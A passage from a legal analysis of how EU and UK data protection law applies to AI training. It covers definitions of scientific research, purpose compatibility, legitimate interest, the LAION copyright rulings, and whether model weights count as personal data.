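Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the centre-right European People's Party, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, lead the European Parliament's work on the file. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the Commission's definition, but they have since proposed opposing versions. Salla's version follows the definition of research and development used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Kaljurand's would delete the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest.

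The OECD's *Frascati Manual* defines research in order to measure spending on it, and its definition includes "experimental development", meaning systematic work to make new products or improve existing ones. A company that trains a new kind of AI model could fit that description quite easily. Under Kaljurand's version, the same company would have to show that its work was autonomous and served the public interest.

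Other members have proposed amendments that mention AI explicitly. Several would confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI systems can be scientific research if the work meets the general conditions. Members from the far left and the far right would exclude the development, training or optimisation of AI. Wyber objects that an exclusion would clash with the Commission's efforts to attract AI researchers to Europe. That is a fair criticism of a blanket exclusion, which would also cover GSPM AI's study of bias. But it does not justify treating every training run as research, and the amendments that keep the general conditions would not do so.

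Some members would prefer no definition because they fear it would become a basis for lighter duties. But the GDPR already contains those lighter duties. Deleting the definition would leave Recital 159 and the EDPB's guidelines in place, so the case-by-case uncertainty that Wyber wants to end would remain.

### The Council's version

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, changed its position on the definition of scientific research. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to have dropped the definition (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). In April 2026, a Council note presented a new proposal on scientific research that several governments had requested.

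By June the governments had a full draft mandate for negotiations with the Parliament. This draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), defined scientific research as research conducted autonomously and independently in order to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. The work had to generate new scientific knowledge or complement existing knowledge, follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, and produce verifiable and transparent results. The draft restored the three elements missing from the Commission's text and came close to the EDPB's six factors. It moved innovation from the definition to a recital.

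The same recital softened the transparency requirement. Under it, transparency "could" involve publishing results, with allowance for trade secrets. Private companies could do research, and others could apply the results commercially. A developer with an unpublished pre-training run would therefore have had some room to argue that it was transparent in another way, perhaps towards an auditor. The developer would still have had to show independence, case by case.

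The governments did not adopt the June draft on schedule. The item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Czech industry association AAVIT. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

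In its statement of 27 November, Science Europe welcomed the progress that the Council's mandate had made on the definition and asked that the final text recognise basic, exploratory and reproducibility research. Reproducibility studies repeat somebody else's experiment to see whether the result holds. They are essential to science, but a strict test of novelty or a test for useful innovation could exclude them.

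Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. In early October, Stroebele Romero (2026) described the camps in the Parliament as still far apart in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The heads of government wanted a deal on all such simplification packages before the end of 2026, which this timetable rules out. Even a narrow definition of scientific research would not entirely stop companies from training on personal data, since the package also has a provision on legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI development.

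### British law, the AI Act and the Data Governance Act

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already added a definition of scientific research to the UK GDPR. It covers any research "that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, and whether commercial or non-commercial. Technological development counts so far as it meets the same test. Only public health studies must be in the public interest to qualify.

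While the bill was before Parliament, the House of Lords voted to require that all scientific research be in the public interest. Supporters of the condition worried that AI companies would use the research label for product development. The government replied that scientists often cannot know in advance whether basic research will benefit the public, and the House of Commons removed the condition.

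The British statute has no list of factors for the test and does not require publication. The developer of the unpublished pre-training run would have a much better case in Britain than under the EDPB's draft, since many people would call its experiments scientific. The British regulator and courts still have some control through the word "reasonably". The retailer's analysis of its customers would probably fail in Britain too.

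The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act takes a narrower approach. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models that someone develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Any second purpose removes the exemption, so a company that sold its model would lose it even if it had published a paper about the model. The university's dementia model would probably qualify as long as only researchers used it. Article 2(8) separately exempts most research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, so a pre-training run can be exempt without being scientific. Neither exemption removes any duty under the GDPR.

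*Mission without definition no more?*, also by Wyber and published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, collects the clues in other EU laws. The most restrictive is in Recital 25 of the Data Governance Act of 2022, which covers data sharing. The recital accepts research under any organisational or financial structure, except research a company conducts "with the aim of developing, enhancing or optimising products or services". That exception would exclude the call-centre company and probably most commercial pre-training. However, the recital applies only within that Act, which the Digital Omnibus would repeal, moving parts of it elsewhere.

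### Copyright and Kneschke v LAION

Courts have had to decide under copyright law whether building an AI dataset is scientific research. The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large numbers of works. Under Article 3, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and the owner cannot forbid this by contract. Under Article 4, anyone, including a company, may copy works for mining unless the owner has reserved the rights, which must be done in a machine-readable way for online material. Germany put these exceptions into sections 60d and 44b of its Copyright Act.

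The copyright exception for research depends on who does the research as well as what it is. A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. It cannot use the exception for a project if a company has decisive influence over the organisation and preferential access to the project's findings. The GDPR has no such conditions, so GSPM AI's study could be scientific research under data protection law even though GSPM AI is not a research organisation under copyright law.

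Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION over one picture. In 2021, LAION's software had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from a stock photo agency's website as part of a routine check of images against their descriptions. The website's terms prohibited access by automated programs. The lawsuit concerned only that copy, not the list of links LAION published or any model that others trained with it.

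The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because section 60d covered the copy. The court defined research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge, and held that a preparatory step is enough if it serves a later gain in knowledge. A dataset does not contain new knowledge when it is first published, but researchers can train models on it and study those models. LAION had published the dataset free of charge, which the court regarded as evidence of a non-commercial purpose.

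The court held that companies' use of the dataset did not change LAION's position, and observed that AI development by companies can also be research. Kneschke had pointed to links between LAION and its supporter Stability AI, but the court did not find that Stability AI had both a decisive influence and preferential access to the results. Preferential access would have been hard to show, since LAION had put the dataset online for everyone.

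On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception, even if others used the dataset commercially. It also held that the general exception in section 44b applied, because the agency's ban was written in ordinary prose and Kneschke had not shown that 2021 software could have read it as a reservation of rights. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

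For purpose limitation, the rulings support the first premise. If they are a guide, a body that collects data for AI research does not lose its research purpose because companies later use what it releases. This protects the collector, and complaints about commercial use would have to be directed at the companies. The Hamburg courts did not decide whether the companies' own copying was lawful. Under copyright law, a company that downloads the images from LAION's links can itself invoke the general exception. The GDPR has no comparable general exception for commercial data mining.

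The comparison is limited because copyright law and the EDPB's draft treat open release differently. Under section 60d, a research body may share its copies only with a defined group for joint research, or with individuals who check the quality of the research. LAION complied by publishing links instead of images. The university in the dementia example publishes the recordings themselves, so the Hamburg rulings are a weaker precedent for it.

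LAION-5B might also be judged differently under data protection law. Its creators described it in a peer-reviewed paper, which helps them on method and verifiability. But they collected links to pictures of people who had not agreed to take part in any study, and set no conditions on who could use the list or for what. The EDPB's school records example, by contrast, has a statutory basis and strict access control. An authority that followed the draft guidelines could accept that LAION's members built the dataset as research but doubt that releasing it to everyone was part of that research.

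## When commercial use is compatible with a research purpose

The call-centre company in branch A is probably not doing scientific research, so it must apply the compatibility test. Reusing commercial data for scientific research does not require the test. A shop may therefore give its sales records to economists for a study without applying it, but economists who gathered such records for a study must apply it before using them to build a shopping app.

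The EDPB describes both directions in one paragraph of its April 2026 draft on research and lists the exceptions in a footnote. Research data may also move without a test into archiving in the public interest, historical research and statistics. Training an AI model is a statistical procedure, so a company might claim the exception for statistics by saying that it only extracts patterns from the recordings. Recital 162 of the GDPR limits this argument, because statistical purposes produce aggregate results, and nobody may use those results to support a decision about a particular person. Software that rates individual calls would fail that condition. A company whose software only transcribes calls has a better case, but it would still have to show that its model contains no personal data.

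Passing data through a research project before using it in a product does not help make the commercial use compatible either. Article 6(4) compares the new purpose with the one for which the data were first collected. If the shop's records go to a university and then to a software company, the company's purpose is, on this wording, compared with the shop's, just as if the company had obtained the records directly.

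### What reuse for research still requires

Suppose a second university downloads the dementia recordings to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease. Neither university needs a compatibility test, but the second still needs a legal basis. It cannot rely on the original consent, because the volunteers agreed only to dementia research. It would have to ask them for new consent or find another basis. It would also need an exception for health data under Article 9, such as explicit consent or a national research law, and its member state may have added further conditions.

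A more general consent form would have avoided much of this. Under the EDPB's draft, broad consent may cover a field, such as oncology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments, but "scientific research" alone is too vague. A form that named research into speech and neurological disease would probably have covered both studies, but the university would have had to check each project against what the volunteers could reasonably expect and tell them about new ones. The EDPB also suggests an independent oversight body or a time limit on consent. In one of its examples, a network of hospitals collects data from each patient for five years and then asks for consent again. But broad consent extends only to research, so the call-centre company could not rely on it to make a product.

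Article 89 also requires safeguards for research. Researchers should use anonymous data where their project allows it, and pseudonymised data otherwise. The EDPB lists many further measures, including ethical review, secure computing environments, contracts that restrict what a recipient may do, and promises that the results will not affect the participants. These safeguards help explain why the law treats the two directions differently. It relaxes the check on purposes because researchers accept other limits, which a company usually drops when it takes the data out of research.

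### The five factors and the *Digi* judgment

Article 6(4) lists what a controller must consider when it tests compatibility:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it includes special categories or criminal records;
4. the possible consequences for the people concerned;
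5. the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The list is not exhaustive, and the factors have no fixed weights. Conaty, in *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, notes that controllers have had little guidance on the test since the GDPR took effect, though older guidance may still apply. Regulators have said even less about how it applies to AI. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) expressly leaves compatibility to the national authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, restate purpose limitation in one sentence and cite a passage of the 2024 opinion. That passage covers how precisely a developer must state its purpose, but not when a second purpose is compatible with the first.

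The most useful authority is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (case C-77/21), a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). After a server fault, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of many of its customers into a test database so that it could find and correct errors. It did not delete the copy afterwards, and an ethical hacker later got into it and warned the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi, which challenged the fine in court.

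According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Court held that purpose limitation does not prevent a controller from filling a test database with existing data if testing is compatible with the original purpose under the five factors. It looked for a "concrete, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, and for a use that did not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. It found a specific link because errors in the customer database could have disrupted the service customers were paying for. But Digi could keep the copy only as long as the tests required.

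Digi was in an easy position on the first two factors because it held the data throughout and used the copy to serve the customers the data described. Neither is true of a company that obtains recordings of a university's volunteers. Lexxion's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation* also expresses regret that the Court did not settle what legal ground a secondary use needs, a point on which lawyers already disagreed.

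### Branch A under the test

The company's best argument for a link between the two purposes is that both projects train a model on the speech of older people. After *Digi*, however, the comparison is between purposes, and it can't be enough that the same data is useful for both, because that is true whenever data is reused. Estimating a memory score and rating a sales call are different aims, and selling the call software contributes nothing to dementia research. A commercial motive does not rule out a link, though. If the company wanted to sell a telephone test for early dementia, the two purposes would be close.

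The volunteers gave their recordings to a university for the study of a disease. The *Generative AI second call for evidence*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats what people reasonably expected when the processing of their data began as a key factor in reusing training data. The consent form is evidence both for and against an expectation of commercial use. It stated that strangers would be able to download the volunteers' voices, but also that this was to let other researchers check and extend the work.

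**The nature of the data.** With the test scores attached, the recordings are health data. The company doesn't need the scores, and discarding them would help its case but not settle it, because the EDPB counts data as sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive information from it. A hesitant voice in a collection made for dementia research could suggest that the speaker has dementia.

**The consequences** for the volunteers favour the company, which has no interest in them as individuals, makes no decisions about them, and might improve a service that some of them use. The remaining risks are that the company leaks its copy of the recordings, or that the model repeats something a volunteer said. An insurer that used the same recordings to estimate its customers' risk of dementia would have a much weaker case on this factor.

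As safeguards, the company could cut the recordings into short clips, remove names and places, and delete its copy after training. The Article 29 Working Party accepted in 2013 that safeguards can partly make up for a change of purpose, so these steps would count toward compatibility. But any company could promise them, and if they were enough by themselves, the other four factors would have little effect.

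An authority would probably find the use incompatible because the link between the purposes is weak and the data is sensitive and was collected in a research context. The mild consequences are the strongest argument for compatibility, and another authority could give them more weight, because the GDPR does not specify how to balance the factors.

### A spelling aid made from public posts

The EDPB's dialect institute is a milder case. It needed no compatibility test to build its spelling app for a second research project. If it simply sold the app instead, it would have to apply the test's five factors.

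The link is close, since the institute studied how people spell the dialect and now helps them to spell it. It never had a relationship with the people who wrote the posts, so their expectations depend mostly on where they posted. In its scraping draft, the EDPB says users can expect developers to collect their posts from a platform that is open to everyone, has no ban on scraping and tells users that others may collect what they post. Users can't expect this on a platform that blocks automated collection and says it does not allow AI training. The EDPB uses these examples to explain the legitimate interest test, but they apply equally well to the second factor.

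Some posts will mention an illness or a political opinion. The institute does not need those details and could reduce the posts to spellings and short phrases before training. The consequences for the writers would then be slight. If the institute took its posts from the first kind of platform and filtered them this way, the sale would probably be compatible with the research purpose.

The institute in this variant is as commercial as the call-centre company, but it has a stronger case for compatibility because its product is close to its research, the writers had published the material themselves, and it can remove nearly everything personal without making the app worse. The second premise, that commercial use is incompatible with research, is therefore too broad. It is true of branch A but not of some other products.

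### When another company downloads the data

Both examples so far are based on the assumption that the compatibility test applies. The test clearly applies to the institute, which collected the posts itself. It may not apply to the call-centre company, which did not make the dementia recordings, because the GDPR is unclear on whether the company's download continues the university's processing or begins a new collection.

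If the company's use of the data is further processing, the original purpose still applies, and the company must show that its own purpose is compatible with it. Article 5(1)(b) supports treating the use as further processing because it restricts what happens to data after collection without specifying who processes it. The EDPB's research draft also supports this reading because it exempts recipients that do research from the compatibility test, which would be pointless if recipients never had to meet it. In practice, if a transfer to a new controller removed the original purpose, any two companies could avoid the rule by passing data between them.

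If the download is a fresh collection, the company states its own purpose, and that purpose does not have to be compatible with the university's. The EDPB's scraping draft leans toward this reading. When a developer trains a model on a dataset that someone else scraped, the EDPB treats the developer and the scraper as separate controllers, each responsible for its own processing. It says the developer needs a legal basis and has to inform people, but it does not tell the developer to compare its purpose with the scraper's.

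This silence is easier to understand for data scraped from the open web. Somebody who writes a blog post about a holiday is not a controller with a specified purpose, so a developer who collects the post has no earlier purpose to compare with its own. The dementia recordings are different because a controller collected them for a purpose that it wrote down, and the company can read about that purpose on the website. The further-processing reading is workable and more persuasive in such a case. The British position is less certain because the UK's amended text is worded more broadly.

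The university has duties on either reading. Publishing the recordings is processing, which needs a legal basis and must fall within the purposes on the consent form. If a volunteer withdraws consent, the university has to take that recording down, and under Article 17(2) it must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the published data, which is hard if it does not know who they are. The EDPB's draft says that a scraper is not in principle responsible for what a later developer does with its dataset. By analogy, the university would be responsible for releasing the recordings, and the company for training on them.

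The company must choose a legal basis, find an exception for health data and, under Article 14, tell the volunteers what it is doing. Under the same article, a controller need not tell people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns commercial developers not to rely on this exemption routinely. In one of its examples, a developer collects posts by 5,000 members of a closed group, with their full names and email addresses, and has to contact each member. In another, the posts are up to 20 years old and carry no direct identifiers, so a notice on the developer's website is enough.

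The call-centre company falls between the two. It has no names, but the university probably does and could forward a message. At the least, the company would have to publish a notice that identifies its source. The EDPB recommends that such a notice link to the original controller and explain the conditions under which that controller collected the data. If the company followed this advice, its notice would disclose that it had trained a call-rating product on recordings from a dementia study.

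The company might argue that the volunteers had made their own data public, which is one of the exceptions in Article 9. The CJEU requires that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to everyone. The volunteers did sign a form that mentioned publication, but the university published the recordings, and the form described the audience as other researchers. The EDPB calls the threshold high, and the company would probably not meet it.

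### Legitimate interest as the legal basis

Companies that train models on data from people they have no contact with can rarely ask for consent. They usually rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which has three conditions. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* on legitimate interest (2024), finalised on 10 November 2026, say that this basis is neither a last resort nor an automatic choice. The controller must assess the three conditions before it processes the data and document the result.

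The EDPB's 2024 opinion applies the conditions to AI models. Under the first, the interest must be lawful, clearly articulated and real, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example. The second is not met if the developer could reach its goal just as well in a less intrusive way, for instance with a model that needs no personal data. Under the third, authorities look at the nature of the data, the scale of the processing and what people could reasonably expect. Mentioning the processing in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to make it reasonably expected.

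Mitigating measures can improve a developer's position, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include replacing names with invented ones, waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. Research also has an advantage in the balancing test, because the EDPB says that a controller can often give genuine scientific research significant weight and does not say the same of commercial training.

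For the call-centre company, better transcription is a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the company could pay elderly speakers to record themselves or ask its own callers for permission. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU accepted that product improvement might be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could prevail where the processing was large-scale and users could not expect it. The EDPB's scraping draft includes an example even closer to branch A. A company that collects public voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator cannot rely on legitimate interest if it takes no extra measures to protect the data or prevent misuse.

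The same draft describes a developer that the EDPB thinks the balance would generally favour. The developer trains a text model only on material that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright reservations, limits how much the model can repeat, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. The two examples suggest that a company can train models commercially only if it is careful.

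The scraping draft covers only private organisations that scrape the web or reuse scraped datasets to develop generative AI. It would apply to a company that trained on the images in LAION-5B, but not to a public university that compiled such a dataset. It does not apply directly to the dementia recordings either, because the university recorded the volunteers itself. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, and the text may still change.

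Legitimate interest and compatibility are separate tests, although they draw on much the same facts. The EDPB warns against confusing whether two purposes are compatible with whether the processing is lawful. The company's own benefit counts only in the legitimate interest test, where a very valuable product can tip the balance of interests. None of the five compatibility factors gives that benefit any weight. On the further-processing reading, the company has to pass both tests.

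### Stating a purpose for a general-purpose model

Unlike the call-centre company, the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its product will be used for. Purpose limitation cannot restrict how data is used unless someone has stated the purpose.

The French authority, CNIL, has the most concrete advice. If a developer already knows how it will use a system, the purpose of development follows from that use. CNIL's example is an organisation that photographs passengers in railway carriages to train software that measures crowding. If the use is still open, the developer must name the type of system and the functions and capabilities it can reasonably foresee. CNIL accepts "development of a voice recognition model" that can identify a speaker and that person's language, age and gender. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because this doesn't specify what the model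 can do.

The ICO takes a stricter view, treating collecting scraped data, training a model and building an application on the model as separate purposes, even within one company. It also thinks a developer with a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to explain why it needs particular data. The ICO received 46 responses from organisations, and the 12 that agreed with its overall analysis made up 75% of those who expressed a view in its survey. It kept its position in *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* and said it would consider adding examples of sufficiently specific purposes to its guidance.

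The EDPB is less definite than either of them. In its 2024 opinion, it says the stages may form one processing activity or several, depending on the case. But it expects developers to explain what they already know at each stage, including whether they plan to sell the model and whether it is mainly for research or commercial use. The scraping draft repeats this advice for general-purpose models whose final use is undecided.

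A laboratory that records its purpose as "research" when it trains a model, and later sells the model, has documented its own change of purpose. Recording "research and commercial" from the start would avoid the change, but the lighter rules for research would then not cover anything that is not genuinely scientific.

CNIL's approach also has a drawback. A longer list of capabilities makes the wording of a purpose more specific, but it also brings more future uses within that purpose. If the university had recorded its volunteers to develop a voice model that could estimate age, language and fluency, the call-centre software would seem much closer to the original purpose. Although the volunteers would have known more about the technology, they would have had less protection against its uses.

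### Is the rule workable for machine learning?

Purpose limitation assumes that a controller knows at the outset what it wants the data for, and critics say this assumption doesn't hold for machine learning. Developers and some law firms told the ICO that the open-ended uses of generative AI make it difficult to state an explicit purpose. Trade bodies said that companies keep improving a model after release, so they wanted no rigid line between development and use. Some financial firms feared that purposes fixed by a developer would restrict what they could do with the finished model.

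The developers argued that nobody can define a specific purpose for training such a model, so the rule should be relaxed. Some civil society groups agreed that nobody can define one, but saw this as a reason to doubt the training.

*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), on the law firm Squire Patton Boggs's Privacy World blog, makes the objection more carefully. It argues that the EDPB admits that a scraper may not know what personal data it has collected, yet imposes duties that only a controller with that knowledge could meet. It also criticises the EDPB's approach to sensitive data, which borrows from the CJEU's judgment in *GC and Others*. That judgment gave search engines some leeway with sensitive pages that they index incidentally. A search engine can remove a result for the person who complains, but a developer cannot reliably remove one person's data from a trained model and can only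 filter its output. The firm concludes that developers are really being held to a standard of documented diligence.

Michèle Finck and Asia Biega defend purpose limitation in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They accept that current practice seems to conflict with both principles, but argue that companies could run data-driven systems on much less data than they do now. They also discuss the obstacles to compliance and propose steps for companies, regulators and researchers. Their strongest evidence concerns the amount of data. It counters the claim that developers must take everything they can find, but a system that works with less data may still have uses that nobody foresaw.

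The critics are most persuasive about general-purpose models trained on scraped data, where the developer knows neither the people in the data nor the eventual uses. They have little to say about branch A, where the university wrote down its purpose, the company knows what it wants to sell, and the 10,000 recordings from one website are easy to identify. A lawyer could apply the rule there in an afternoon, though the company would probably dislike the answer.

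### The Digital Omnibus and AI training

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, stating explicitly that controllers may, where appropriate, rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems and models. Controllers would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, with particular attention to children, and obtain consent where another law requires it. They would also have to minimise the data they select, protect data that remains in the model, be more transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object. A separate exception would cover sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite measures to keep it out.

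The Commission argues that AI depends on data, including personal data, and that developers need legal certainty. The Irish authority provided some evidence for the second point in September 2024, when it asked the EDPB for an opinion and said that the national authorities had no harmonised position. The opinion has since filled part of that gap, and it already allows developers to rely on legitimate interest if they meet the three conditions. On paper, Article 88c therefore changes less than its critics and supporters tend to suggest.

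The Austrian privacy organisation noyb objects that the provision favours AI in a law that is supposed to treat all technologies alike. A company that could not justify a use of personal data in an ordinary database might find it easier to justify with AI. noyb also doubts that the right to object would help, because people do not know which developers hold their data. This is true in branch A, where the volunteers have never heard of the call-centre company. If they object after training, it is too late to keep their voices out of the model.

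The unconditional right to object still improves on the present rule, which requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation and sometimes lets the controller refuse. Developers could make the right effective by announcing their sources in advance and waiting before they start training. Article 88c does not specify such a waiting period, although the EDPB already lists one among its mitigating measures.

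The proposal deals with the legal basis, not compatibility, so its effect on research data depends on the unsettled question of whether a new controller's download counts as further processing or as a fresh collection. If it is further processing, the call-centre company would still have to show that rating calls is compatible with dementia research, and Article 88c would not help it. If it is a fresh collection, the company's two main hurdles are legitimate interest and Article 9. The proposal would make the first easier to meet, but its new exception to Article 9 would be of little use, because a company that deliberately downloads recordings from a dementia study has not come across health data by accident.

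## Whether model weights are personal data

In branch B, the call-centre company has only the weights of the university's dementia model, and nobody could read a name or hear a voice in them. Purpose limitation can apply to the company only if the weights count as personal data. Regulators disagree about what training leaves in a model, partly because they interpret the law differently and partly because they make different assumptions about how much models memorise.

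### Who is identifiable, and for whom

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The CJEU applied this test in *Breyer* (2016), a case about German government websites that stored their visitors' IP addresses. Only an internet provider could match an address to a customer, but a website operator might obtain the match through the authorities after a cyberattack, and the Court thought this could count as a means reasonably likely to be used. The Court would disregard a means that the law prohibits, or one that takes so much time, money and work that the risk of identification is insignificant.

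In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court considered whether the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded comments are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. Deloitte had no key, so the comments could be anonymous in its hands if it had no realistic way of finding out who wrote them. The Board did have the key, so Deloitte's position did not excuse the Board's failure to tell people who would receive their comments.

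The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft published in July, start from this relative view. A controller first works out for whom the data is meant to be anonymous, and then asks what each of those parties could do with it. For the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that somebody could treat them differently, even without a name. One of the draft's examples is "the one with the northern accent", a detail that a model trained on voices could plausibly reveal.

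The EDPB interprets the means of identification broadly. A controller must consider what a recipient could achieve by hiring a specialist, and may also have to consider relatives, journalists and criminals. The EDPB advises against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection, so the university could not make its weights anonymous by adding a clause to the licence. Re-identification also gets easier over time, so a model that was anonymous when the university published it might not stay anonymous. According to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification faster and cheaper.

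A dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If some records fail this test and the holder does not handle them separately, the EDPB treats the entire dataset as containing personal data. Nobody can reliably remove one volunteer's data from a set of weights and leave the rest intact, so by the same reasoning the GDPR would apply to the whole set if somebody could extract a single volunteer's details from the model.

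### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority made the clearest case that model weights are not personal data in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting one short fragment, or token, after another. The paper's first premise is that training does not store names anywhere. Software splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into tokens of a few letters each, and training adjusts weights that express how tokens go together across the whole body of text.

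The second premise is legal. The CJEU has found personal data in strings of characters that mean nothing to an ordinary reader, such as an IP address or the code advertisers use to record a user's consent choices. But each of those strings marked one particular user, and somebody could use it to look that user up. In Hamburg's view, no token or weight identifies a person in this way.

Hamburg also considered experiments in which researchers had recovered training text from models. It argued that such attacks usually require disproportionate effort, and that a model may produce a true statement about somebody by coincidence. It concluded that storing an LLM is not processing of personal data. On this view, people can demand access to, or erasure of, an AI system's inputs and outputs, but they have no such rights over the model itself. The Danish authority had taken a similar position in 2023.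 Hamburg did not exempt training from the GDPR.

The first premise is accurate but does little to support the conclusion. A compressed archive of medical files also contains no readable names, and its individual bits are meaningless, yet nobody would call it anonymous, because ordinary software can restore the files. The same objection applies to the second premise if running the model is enough to reveal facts about a named person. Hamburg's conclusion therefore depends mostly on its claims about effort and coincidence, which researchers can test.

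### Case-by-case assessment

In December 2024 the EDPB declined to adopt Hamburg's general rule. It reasoned that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a way that hides the connection, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, from which someone may be able to obtain it. In the EDPB's view, it did not matter whether the information obtained was accurate or a wrong statistical guess. Under its test, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant both that someone will extract their personal data directly from the model and that someone will obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or not.

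Some models don't need the test. The EDPB does not accept that a model can be anonymous if its developer designed it to supply information about the people in its training data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that voice. If the university had built a voice generator that could imitate volunteer 4,071's voice, the weights would plainly be personal data.

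For other models, the EDPB lists evidence an authority should look at, including how the developer chose its sources and removed personal data from them, the ratio of training data to weights, and whether the developer trained with a technique such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what any one record can contribute. The list also includes the results of attacks the developer has tried on its own model, though a successful test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. An authority may demand more of a public model, such as the university's, than of one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people can probe a public model by unknown methods.

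If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that a developer took effective measures to make its model anonymous, the EDPB says the authority may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. That finding does not itself prove that the weights contain personal data, but developers risk it if they do not document their measures. Hamburg's rule, however, would require no evidence about an individual model.

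The test's flexibility has drawn criticism. Euronews (2024) quoted Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of EDRi, who thought such a fine distinction was unrealistic in practice and expected the authorities' wide discretion to lead to inconsistent enforcement. The early disagreement between Hamburg and the other authorities suggests that this fear was reasonable.

CNIL set out a rough procedure for the case-by-case assessment in July 2025. A developer that has trained a model on personal data should assess whether the model is anonymous, normally by trying to extract personal data from it, and keep a record of the result. If the model is not anonymous, a company that builds a product on it may still be able to show that the product as a whole prevents extraction, for example because it filters the output and gives users no access to the weights. CNIL has also begun a project called PANAME with the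 French cybersecurity agency to develop software for extraction tests.

The ICO has accepted since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data. The simplest cases are models built with older techniques such as support vector machines, which keep some training examples in the finished model by design. Slaughter and May's *ICO looks at individuals rights in GenAI* summarises an earlier consultation on generative AI, in which the ICO explained that models retain imprints of personal data and can output memorised passages without anyone asking for them.

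On 8 October 2026 the ICO published the results of its supervision of large AI developers, together with a set of expectations. Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists "models and personal data" as one of the five topics the expectations cover. Press reports such as DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) mention the ICO's position on whether foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, may contain personal data, but do not describe it. They do report that the ICO considers current training practices hard to reconcile with British data protection law. The ICO has taken this problem to the government because it does not think developers and regulators can solve it alone (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026).

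### How much models memorise

Recent experiments on memorisation have mostly used books, because researchers can check a model's output against the printed text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely various models were to continue a book word for word. Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, meaning it would reproduce passages of about 40 words from that part of the book exactly at least half the time. It had memorised 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel. Meta's first model of similar size, from 2023, had memorised only about 4% of the Harry Potter book.

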